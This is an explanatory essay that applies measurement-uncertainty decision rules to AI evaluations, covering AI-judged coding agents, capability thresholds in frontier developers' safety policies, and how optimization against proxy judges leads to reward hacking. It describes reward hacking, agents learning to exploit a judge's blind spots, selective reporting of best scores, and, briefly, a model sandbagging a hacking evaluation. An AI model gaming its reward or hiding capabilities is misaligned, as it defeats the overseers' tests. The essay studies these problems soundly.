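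The 0.60 is a tolerance limit. The measured merge rate is 0.64 with a standard uncertainty of 0.050, so the true rate could be above or below the limit. The company needs a rule for deciding whether such a result passes.

### The tolerance comes from the consequences

Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets a stated requirement. In its 2012 guide to the subject, JCGM describes the choice of tolerance limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of falling short of the intended quality. If a new tool cut the reviewing time to 20 minutes, the company's limit would fall to 0.40, even with the same judge and panel. A better judge would reduce the uncertainty but leave the limit at 0.60.

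If the company instead passed any agent within 0.10 of the requirement, because its result is uncertain by ±0.10, measuring less precisely would lower its standard. An agent at 0.50 would pass, even though maintainers lose five minutes for every patch at that level. If the panel had read only 50 patches instead of 200, the expanded uncertainty would be 0.15, and an agent could pass at 0.45.

A company can also choose its uncertainty to fit the tolerance. If its result would pass only with a standard uncertainty below 0.025, someone may be tempted to report only the sampling row of the budget, which is 0.023. The interval would then meet the requirement, but other maintainers would be just as likely to disagree with the panel.

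A designer still has to compare the tolerance with the measurement uncertainty, because a tolerance is of little use if nobody can measure well enough to check it. JCGM compares them using the measurement capability index, *C*ₘ = *T*/(4*u*), where *T* is the full width of the tolerance and *u* is the standard uncertainty. The shaft's tolerance is 0.10 mm wide and the inspector's standard uncertainty is 0.005 mm, so the index is 5. If the micrometer made the uncertainty five times larger, the index would be 1, and a reading would have to fall in roughly the central tenth of the tolerance to give a 95% probability that the shaft was acceptable. The shop would then need a better micrometer, since a wider tolerance would let through shafts that don't turn properly.

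### Three rules for a doubtful reading

The shaft may be at most 20.05 mm thick, and an inspector reads 20.045 mm. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the inspector knew little about the shaft beforehand, the probability that it meets the upper limit is

*P* = Φ((*T*ᵤ − *y*)/*u*)

where *T*ᵤ is the upper tolerance limit, *y* is the reading, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. Here *z* is 1 and *P* is 0.84, which leaves a 16% chance that the shaft is too thick.

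JCGM distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true diameter, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the reading. The distance between them is the guard band. A decision rule sets the acceptance limit, and three choices are common.

Under *simple acceptance*, the two limits are the same and the shaft passes. An item that measures exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being out of tolerance. Metrologists also call this rule "shared risk", because the maker and the buyer both bear the risk of a wrong decision. The maker and buyer usually also agree on a maximum uncertainty. For example, inspectors of measuring instruments have used simple acceptance only if the expanded uncertainty is at most a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed to have.

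*Guarded acceptance* moves the acceptance limit inside the tolerance. With a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty, 0.01 mm, the limit is 20.04 mm and the shaft fails. The maker bears the uncertainty by scrapping some good shafts.

*Guarded rejection* moves the limit outside the tolerance, so that the inspector rejects a shaft only on clear evidence that it is bad. In JCGM's example, police enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h with a radar that has a standard uncertainty of 2%. They want to be 99.9% sure before they accuse anyone, so they issue tickets only when the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. This protects drivers from wrongful tickets, but it also lets some speeding drivers go unticketed, at the risk of other road users.

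| Rule | Upper acceptance limit | Reading of 20.045 mm | Who bears the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 20.05 mm | Pass | Maker and buyer |
| Guarded acceptance | 20.04 mm | Fail | Maker |
| Guarded rejection | 20.06 mm | Pass | Buyer |

The width of the guard band is another policy decision. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international body for laboratory accreditation, lists several widths as multiples of the expanded uncertainty *U*. A band of 0.83*U* keeps the risk of accepting a bad item below 5%, *U* keeps it below 2.5%, and 3*U* keeps it below one in a million. The default width in the standard for machined parts has also changed. JCGM's guide gives it as *U*, but the 2017 edition in ILAC's list uses 0.83*U*, so a shaft that failed under the earlier edition can pass under the later one.

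For this reason, ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before anyone takes a measurement. The customer chooses the rule and takes the risk of a wrong decision.

### Does the coding agent pass?

The company's requirement is a lower limit, so the formula becomes *P* = Φ((*y* − *T*ₗ)/*u*), where *T*ₗ is the lower tolerance limit. With *y* = 0.64, *T*ₗ = 0.60 and *u* = 0.050, *z* is 0.8 and *P* is 0.79. The agent passes under simple acceptance, with a 21% chance that its true merge rate is below 0.60.

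If the company accepts at most a 5% chance of that, *z* must be at least 1.645. The acceptance limit is then 0.60 + 1.645 × 0.050, or about 0.68, and the agent fails. Under guarded rejection with the same 5% limit, the company would reject only an agent scoring below 0.52.

The 21% depends on a flat prior, meaning the company considered every merge rate equally plausible before the test. Suppose instead that its earlier agents had true merge rates averaging 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Combining that record with the new result by Bayes' theorem gives a best estimate of 0.595 and a 56% chance that the agent is below the limit. The company has a reason to ignore the record, because it has replaced the language model behind the agent with a stronger one. A flat prior would be much harder to defend for a small update to the old agent.

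A guard band reduces one kind of mistake by increasing another. JCGM calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. They are easy to calculate for two imaginary agents, one slightly too weak and one good enough:

| | Acceptance limit 0.60 | Acceptance limit 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a true rate of 0.55 passes | 16% | 0.5% |
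| Agent with a true rate of 0.65 fails | 16% | 73% |

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wasted time is all that matters, the agent at 0.55 wastes 2.5 minutes of maintainers' time per patch and the agent at 0.65 saves them 2.5 minutes. Because these amounts are equal, the company does best with simple acceptance, which here means accepting any agent whose expected rate is above 0.60. The 5% rule makes sense if accepting a weak agent does more harm than rejecting a good one, for instance because the weak agent's bad patches also hide security flaws.

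To pass at 0.64 under the 5% rule, the company would need a standard uncertainty of at most 0.04/1.645, or 0.024. Adding test tasks can't reduce it that far, because the choice of maintainers alone contributes 0.030. Even with unlimited tasks and unlimited patches read by the same panel, the combined uncertainty would be 0.032, and the risk would still be about 11%.

The company would have to involve more maintainers. Four independent panels would reduce the 0.030 to 0.015. If they read about 630 patches between them, the company could drop the AI judge and use the panels' verdicts directly, which would reduce the uncertainty to 0.024. However, the new measurement could just as well give 0.61 as 0.64 again, and at 0.61 the agent would fail. Improving the agent may be the better investment, although an agent would need a true rate of about 0.75 to have a 90% chance of passing the present test.

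The company might also repeat the test until the agent passes. An agent with a true rate of exactly 0.60 has a 5% chance of passing each test, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tests with fresh tasks and panels. An agreement to stop after one test, or to average all the tests, prevents this only if the company makes it before testing begins.

ILAC also allows rules with more than two outcomes. With a guard band of *U* = 0.10, the agent would pass at 0.70 or above and receive a "conditional pass" between 0.60 and 0.70. After a conditional pass, the company could release the agent to a few projects and count how many of its patches the maintainers merge.

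ILAC warns against confusing the risk for one item with the average risk over everything a process produces. A rule that wrongly passes 2% of items on average can still pass an item whose own chance of being bad is close to 50%, because its reading lies at the limit. A customer would therefore learn little about a model that had barely passed from an AI company's assurance that its test rarely passes a bad model.

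### When the limit is a ceiling

Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or produce a biological weapon. The tolerance for these capabilities is an upper limit, so a test that is too weak makes the model look safer than it is.

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 12%, with a standard uncertainty of 4 percentage points. That score is two standard uncertainties below the limit, so the risk of wrongly passing the model appears to be 2.3%.

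The testers may not have found the prompts and tools that bring out the model's full ability, a problem known as under-elicitation. The developer believes that better prompts and tools would add between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely. Because this error can only make the score too low, the developer should add 5 points to the score rather than just widen the interval on both sides. It should also include the correction's standard uncertainty, 5/√3 or 2.9 points, in the total. The result is then 17% with a standard uncertainty of 4.9 points, and the risk is 27%.

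The model may also improve before the next test, for example through better tools. If the developer expects a gain of 4 points, the best estimate for that date is 21%, which is above the limit. Assuming the same uncertainty, keeping the risk below 5% until then would have required an original score of about 3%.

The European Union asks for an allowance of this kind. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a developer defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and justifies which risks it considers acceptable. It must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and takes account of "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three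 areas:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment
- the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which users may circumvent or disable

In metrology terms, the second item is measurement uncertainty. The first is closer to drift between calibrations, and the third concerns a different quantity, the effectiveness of the safeguards. Allowing for all three is sensible, but the Measure combines them in one margin and provides no formula. It also sets no maximum probability of wrongly accepting a risk. If it did, a developer could calculate the guard band from its own uncertainty, as the coding company did. As written, two developers with the same score and the same uncertainty could choose very different margins and both call them appropriate.

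The chapter also lets developers express a risk in words, such as "moderate", but they can't subtract a margin of 8 points from a word. A developer could move the risk up one category to be safe, but the size of that step would depend on how the developer had defined the categories.

Measure 7.2 partly makes up for the missing formula by requiring the developer to report details of its safety margins to the EU's AI Office. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can therefore question a margin, although the public may see only a summary of the report.

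The tolerance is also less certain here than for a shaft. JCGM notes that officials who set limits for food safety or environmental protection may find it hard to assess the consequences of a wrong decision. It keeps this doubt separate from measurement uncertainty and treats the limit as fixed. For the hacking test, nobody knows whether the danger begins at 20% or at 10%. A cautious developer can choose 10%, but should record that choice separately from the guard band. Otherwise an auditor cannot tell whether the developer allowed for a poor test, doubt about the limit, or both.

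A laboratory's customer chooses the decision rule and bears the risk, whereas an AI developer usually sets its own limit, designs its own test and chooses its own rule. The people an attack would harm have no part in agreeing to these choices.

### Buffers in the developers' own frameworks

Several AI developers have published frameworks that connect dangerous capabilities to safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them and finds that most describe capability thresholds, which the developer compares with its test results. The guard band is a buffer between the tested model and the threshold.

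Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a numerical buffer. A tested model had to be a factor of six below the threshold in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in method. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, explaining in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the right size. The log contains no derivation of the factor of six from the error of any test. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute. With that interval, a sixfold buffer would have left a factor of only 1.5 for everything else, including mistakes in the tests.

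Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) replaced the number with words. The company had to show that a model was "sufficiently far below" each threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. This was guarded acceptance, but the policy did not state the width of the guard band. For the thresholds on automated AI research, the policy also set an earlier checkpoint, which was the ability to perform a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could not do this was safely below the thresholds, so the checkpoint worked as a guard band that outsiders could at least picture.

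Models soon became too capable for such a simple argument. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two research thresholds, but wrote in its public log of policy updates that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the whole policy two weeks later.

The current version, in force since July 2026, has numbers in one of its thresholds but no numerical buffer. Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research crossed if it determines that its models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or that AI has plausibly helped double the pace of progress. Unlike in 2025, a doubtful result does not automatically count as a crossing. Instead, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months with its evidence and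 reasoning.

Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm without stronger safeguards. The February 2025 version sets an "alert threshold" for early-warning tests, a score which signals that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If rapid progress made the "safety buffer" too small, the company could test more often or move the threshold. The buffer is meant to cover growth in capability between tests, but it has no fixed size.

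In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 it introduced Tracked Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes these as capturing significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching one triggers a proportionate assessment and safeguards. A tracked level is a second tolerance limit with its own justification, because the risks there are already significant, though it also gives the company an earlier warning, much as a guard band would. A score just below a tracked level is as doubtful as a score just below a critical level.

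The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "indicative thresholds" for automated tests. These are scores that OpenAI chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability and should be investigated more closely. Like DeepMind with its alert thresholds, OpenAI sets them separately for each test instead of applying one general buffer.

### Would a number be false precision?

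Anthropic's experience supports the view that a numerical margin can look more exact than it is. In its review of the first year, the company reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions about any buffer. It had relied on rough estimates, although a reader of the original policy could easily have believed that the buffer was being measured.

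The forum discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a second number from the same policy, a 50% success rate on tasks listed in an appendix, which served as the warning sign for autonomous self-replication. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic calls those tasks placeholders and reports that it later replaced them with what it considered a stronger assessment. A 50% success rate on one set of tasks can represent a different level of ability from 50% on another, so changing the tasks could move the threshold and any margin measured from it.

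GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* discusses the 2026 rewrite as a whole and makes the related argument that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It adds that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the changes and how other companies react. A published margin may also encourage developers to use all of it, as some manufacturers have done with the tolerances in official tests.

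These are good reasons to distrust a number without a basis, but an unstated margin is worse for anyone who has to check it. Anthropic could discover and publish its shortfall because its policy set the number at six, whereas nobody could find a shortfall against "sufficiently far below". When the company judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, outsiders could read its reasons but had no promised margin to compare with the remaining distance.

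A rough margin need not be arbitrary. The coding company's 0.030 for the choice of maintainers is also a judgement, but the budget lists the assumed range of five points and the rule that converts it into an uncertainty. Anyone who thinks ten points is more realistic can redo the calculation in a minute. A developer could present the hacking test in the same way, with separate lines for the 20% limit, the 12% score, the allowances for elicitation and growth, and the 5% risk. An auditor could then dispute the 10 points for elicitation without rejecting the whole assessment.

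Some of these figures could come from data. ILAC explains that laboratories testing athletes for drugs add a fixed guard band to the permitted concentration before they report a violation. The World Anti-Doping Agency calculates this guard band from a maximum acceptable uncertainty, which it usually takes from the results of comparison rounds between laboratories. Every athlete gets the same allowance, regardless of how good the laboratory is.

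AI developers could begin a similar record by predicting each new model's score before testing it and publishing how far off each prediction was. If the predictions for ten models were off by an average of 6 points in either direction, it would be hard to defend a 4-point allowance for growth that included no uncertainty. Measure 4.1 already calls for developers to consider the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which they can do only if they have kept records of that accuracy.

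Until such a record exists, a developer can label its margin as a judgement and set a date for revising it. The margin would still not cover errors that an uncertainty budget cannot include, such as those from a model deliberately doing badly on the hacking test. In that case, the model's 12% result is weak evidence of what it can do, and a guard band of 8 or even 15 points would not make the result safe to use.

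## Why a stated uncertainty fails once the score is optimized

The coding company's result of 0.64 ± 0.10 applies to patches that nobody has selected by score. The company plans to use the scores for selection, perhaps by having the agent write several patches for each bug report and keeping the one with the highest score, or by training the agent on the judge's verdicts. Either way, patches reach the maintainers because they scored well, and some scored well only because the judge was wrong. The judge's errors will therefore be larger on these patches than on the calibration sample, even if the judge, its prompt and the maintainers have not changed.

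### Choosing the best of a hundred patches

The effect is easiest to calculate if the judge gives each patch a numerical score instead of a verdict. Let *V* be the true value of a patch and *X* the judge's error, so that the score is *U* = *V* + *X*. Suppose that, over the reference policy's patches, *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.75, respectively. The score then has a variance of 1² + 0.75² = 1.5625 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so its correlation with the true value is 1/1.25 = 0.8.

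The company generates 100 patches and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the chosen patch has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.25 = 3.1. The expected true value of a patch with score *u* is

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* × Var(*V*)/(Var(*V*) + Var(*X*)) = 0.64*u*

The chosen patch therefore has an expected true value of 2.0, and the other 1.1 of its score is error. The average error over all 100 patches is still zero.

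The interval around the score also fails after selection. An interval of ±1.5, or two standard deviations of the error, contains the true value for 95% of all patches but only about 72% of the chosen ones.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. It showed that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and a standard deviation of 1 in each estimate, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate is smaller when the options really differ. If their true values lie 1 apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The paper originally gave this last figure as 0.22, which Smith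 and Winkler (2007) corrected.

Their remedy is Bayesian. The analyst combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are, which pulls high estimates down. In the patch example, multiplying every score by 0.64 removes the bias. The same patch still wins, because all the scores shrink by the same factor, but the company no longer expects too much of it. To calculate the 0.64, the company has to know both variances and trust that the errors are normal and independent.

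Online companies have the same problem with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly assigned users. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments selected for launch often have exaggerated estimated effects and invalid confidence intervals.

### Reporting the best of several evaluations

A developer can also evaluate a finished model under several configurations and report the best result. If *K* configurations differ only by noise with standard deviation σ, the expected inflation is σ times the average maximum of *K* standard normal draws. Messing simulated this with the variances from a task in which AI judges rated political ideology on a scale from 1 to 5. With ten configurations, the reported score was 0.26 points too high.

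Averaging over eight prompt wordings reduced this advantage by only 12%, because 73% of the exploitable variance came from overall differences between judges. Using three judges with a single prompt reduced it by 30%, and three judges with five prompts by 46%.

Before launching Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the highest-scoring one. Messing, who takes this case from an earlier investigation, estimates that 27 variants would give roughly 40% more inflation than ten. The formula gives only 30% more, because the average maximum rises from 1.54 for ten draws to 2.00 for 27, which would raise the inflation from 0.26 to 0.34 points. With Messing's own value for 27 draws, 1.95, the increase would be 27%. Inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, and even 1,000 configurations would only about double the figure for ten.

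The formula also assumes that the variants are equally good. Meta's 27 variants were different models, so the one with the best score was probably also better than the average variant. If true quality varied as much as the noise did, the inflation would be 1.41σ instead of 2.00σ.

Only errors that differ between the candidates contribute to this inflation. Suppose the coding company tests ten versions of its agent, all with a true merge rate of 0.64, on 400 fresh tasks each. An unusually strict panel lowers all ten scores together, so it doesn't affect which version wins. Neither does an error in the judge correction, provided the versions write similar patches. Only the sampling error of 0.023 differs between versions. The best of the ten would score 0.64 + 1.54 × 0.023, or about 0.675 on average, just below the 0.68 an agent needs to pass under the company's 5% rule.

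### Errors bounded everywhere and errors bounded on average

Selection can do only limited damage if the proxy is never far wrong. Suppose the proxy *U* is within *e* of the true value *V* for every possible patch. Let *a* be the patch with the highest true value and *b* the patch with the highest proxy score. Then

*V*(*b*) ≥ *U*(*b*) − *e* ≥ *U*(*a*) − *e*

*U*(*a*) − *e* ≥ *V*(*a*) − 2*e*

The first line uses the error bound for *b* and the fact that *b* has the highest proxy score. The second uses the error bound for *a*. The company loses at most 2*e* compared with the best possible patch, however hard it optimizes.

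A calibration measures the judge's average error only over the patches that the reference policy writes, so it gives no such bound. Suppose the judge scores patches from 0 to 1 and is exactly right except about one kind of patch, which makes up 1 in 1,000. These patches have a true value of 0.1, but the judge gives them 1.0, a higher score than any other patch gets. The average error is 0.0009, which no practical calibration would distinguish from zero. If the company picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 patches for each bug report, it will pick a patch of this kind 63% of the time. If an agent is trained until it writes only patches of this kind, the judge's average error on them is 0.9.

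An average error can still support a guarantee if the company also limits how far the policy moves. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a bound that multiplies the root-mean-square error under the reference policy by √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference. In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.9 × √0.001, or about 0.028. When the share of patches with the 0.9 error rises from 1 in 1,000 to all of them, the chi-squared divergence is 999 and the multiplier is √1000, or about 31.6. The bound is then 0.9, exactly the fully trained agent's error, so it can't be improved without knowing more about where the errors lie.

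Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, connect the two kinds of bound with a single measure:

ε_β = (1/β) ln E[exp(β × error²)]

As β approaches zero, ε_β approaches the mean squared error, and as β grows, it approaches the square of the largest error. For the 1-in-1,000 fault, the square root of ε_β rises from 0.028 towards 0.9, and is about 0.38 at β = 10. The fault hardly affects the average, but it dominates ε_β when β is large.

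Developers would prefer a bound on the gap between proxy and true reward that holds everywhere, but Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this unrealistic because in many of the cases they examined, the gap could be arbitrarily large in some situations. One case is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow among human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down, and commutes became worse than under the original policy.

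They also found an earlier definition of a safe proxy too strict, because it allowed only proxies equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. They therefore define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, here called the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy yields a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. This definition fits how people choose proxies, since designers normally have typical behaviour in mind. But it doesn't limit the proxy's error in situations the reference policy never reaches.

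### What a correlation of 0.8 guarantees

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated how much true improvement a correlation can guarantee. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one under the reference policy. Let *r* be their correlation and *g* the proxy gain, meaning the new policy's average rescaled proxy score. Then

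true gain ≥ *r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²)

The first term is the gain the company would expect from the correlation. The second is the most the judge's errors could subtract from that gain.

To derive the bound, let the rescaled true reward be *rP* + √(1 − *r*²)*W*, where *P* is the rescaled proxy and *W* is the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. Under the reference policy, *W* has mean zero, standard deviation one and no correlation with *P*. Let *L* be a patch's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The new policy's average of *W* equals the reference policy's average of *LW*, which equals the reference policy's average of (*L* − 1 − *gP*)*W* because *W* has mean zero and is uncorrelated with *P*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the root mean square of *W*, which is 1, times that of *L* − 1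 − *gP*, which is √(χ² − *g*²).

For best-of-*n* sampling, every term can be calculated. Rank the reference policy's patches by score from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Choosing the best of *n* multiplies the probability of a patch at rank *q* by *nq*^(*n*−1). The average square of this ratio is *n*²/(2*n* − 1), and subtracting 1 gives

χ² = (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1)

The table below gives the results for normal scores and *r* = 0.8. The fourth column assumes independent normal errors, as in the first example, and the last column gives the guarantee.

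| *n* | Proxy gain *g* | χ² | True gain, independent normal error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| 21 | 1.89 | 9.76 | 1.51 | 0.02 |
| 22 | 1.91 | 10.26 | 1.53 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | 2.01 | −1.93 |

The guarantee peaks at *n* = 4 or 5 and disappears at *n* = 22, while the true gain under independent normal error keeps rising. Both columns are consistent with a correlation of 0.8. They differ because the guarantee must hold for the least favourable true reward with that correlation. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for this reward, which is low for the patches whose probability the new policy has increased most.

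At *n* = 21, the least favourable true reward rises with the score at first and is 1.2 standard deviations above average at the 90th percentile. It then drops steeply, to about 1.0 below average at the 99th percentile. A judge with this pattern of error ranks ordinary patches well but badly overrates those with the highest scores. Few patches score that high, so the drop hardly affects the correlation, but the highest-scoring of 21 patches is often in that range.

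A company that knows only the correlation can't tell which of the two columns applies to it. Nothing makes a judge's errors independent of quality, so the independent case is too optimistic as a default. The worst case is too pessimistic as a forecast because it requires the errors to match the selection rule exactly.

The coding company's 200 verdicts show the difference between harmless and harmful movement. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the panel's is 0.53. If the company only discards the patches that the judge rejects, χ² equals *g*² and the second term of the bound vanishes. The guaranteed merge rate is then 81%, the share of accepted patches that the panel would merge. This works because discarding rejected patches doesn't favour some accepted patches over others. Training may favour some over others. An agent that learned to write only patches like the 27 that the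 judge wrongly accepted would also raise its acceptance rate to 100%, but its merge rate would be zero.

### Errors with heavy tails

The normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare, but many other distributions do not. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how well a limit on the KL divergence works when errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

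The paper's first theorem applies when rewards under the reference policy have a heavy tail. For any average reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that average while staying within the limit. It behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward.

This requires little divergence from the reference policy. To raise its average reward by at least 10, a policy can produce rewards above *t* with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behave as before. The KL divergence required depends on how rare such rewards were under the reference policy.

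| Reward above | How often | KL if the tail is 1/*t*³ (heavy) | KL if the tail is e^(−*t*) (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make its divergence arbitrarily small by obtaining larger rewards less often. With the light tail, the extreme rewards are so improbable under the reference policy that the divergence stays near 10. If the enormous rewards are errors, the policy in the last row is no better than the reference policy, because 99.999% of its outputs are the same as before. The chi-squared divergence would reveal the change in this example, since for the heavy tail it grows from about 10,000 in the first row to 100 million in the last.

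Selecting by score leads to the same result. Suppose a patch scores 10 and true values follow a standard normal distribution. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.75, the expected split is 6.4 of true value and 3.6 of error. If the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³, an error above 10 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, while a true value above 10 has a probability below 1 in 10²³, so almost the entire score is error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, the expected true value of the outputs above a score threshold falls back to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, they prove that the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that true value has no upper limit.

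Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and Starling, which has 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, Starling's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, the results were ambiguous. They also searched directly for inputs with high rewards. The best one was a very poor exploit, because using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

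These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the tests measured the distribution of rewards, not errors. Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards could have heavier tails. A reward with an upper limit, such as the coding judge's score of 0 or 1, rules out the unlimited gains in their first theorem but not over-optimization.

The independence assumption is the weaker part of the favourable result, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. For example, an omitted feature creates errors that depend on what the agent gave up to raise its score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that even normally distributed scores can lead to over-optimization when their spread differs between good and bad answers.

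They consider problems whose answers can be checked, so that best-of-*n* becomes a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the wrong side catches up at roughly

*n** = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

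On a set of school mathematics problems, one reward model scored correct answers at −2.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.70, and wrong answers at −4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.18. The formula gives a crossover near 22 answers, although the approximation is rough for so few.

Yano and colleagues had reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In 71% of the pairs, correct answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of wrong answers varied more. With one reward model, accuracy over the whole data set rose from 33% when choosing among 32 answers to 39% when choosing among 8,192. In the cases where over-optimization occurred, accuracy fell from 16% to 5%. An evaluator who looked only at the overall accuracy would have missed this drop and recommended choosing among more answers.

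### What a calibration sample contains

Half the time, the highest-scoring of 100 patches comes from the top 0.7% of the reference policy's scores. The coding company's 200 labelled patches include only one or two from that range, so its correction is based almost entirely on patches that would not be chosen. A fault that affects 1 patch in 1,000 has an 18% chance of appearing among the 200.

A curve fitted to the errors in a sample may not predict the extreme errors, because a normal curve and a heavy-tailed one can look almost the same over the middle 95% of the data. Even the tail of the scores, which needs no human labels, is difficult to measure. Hsu and colleagues estimated how densely scores cluster near the top of the scale for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found large differences between prompts. An estimate averaged over all prompts could therefore be wrong for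 many of them. They also warn that their estimates become noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

Even if the company knew the tail of the score distribution, it would still need to know how often the highest scores are wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives a formula in which errors on the best outputs have by far the largest effect on the result of training. A proxy that is inaccurate on those outputs can look acceptable while the KL divergence is small, then fail as it grows. A proxy that ranks excellent outputs correctly can still work well if it is inaccurate on poor ones.

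The company could use its maintainers' time better by letting the judge score 29,000 patches and asking the panel to read only the top 200. That would show how reliable the judge is in the range where a best-of-100 winner usually falls, but not how it scores patches that the agent learns to write only during training.

### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of how the score on the true objective changes as optimization continues. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers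 against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score *R*:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly errors overtake it. Both depend on the proxy model and the method. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is gone at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

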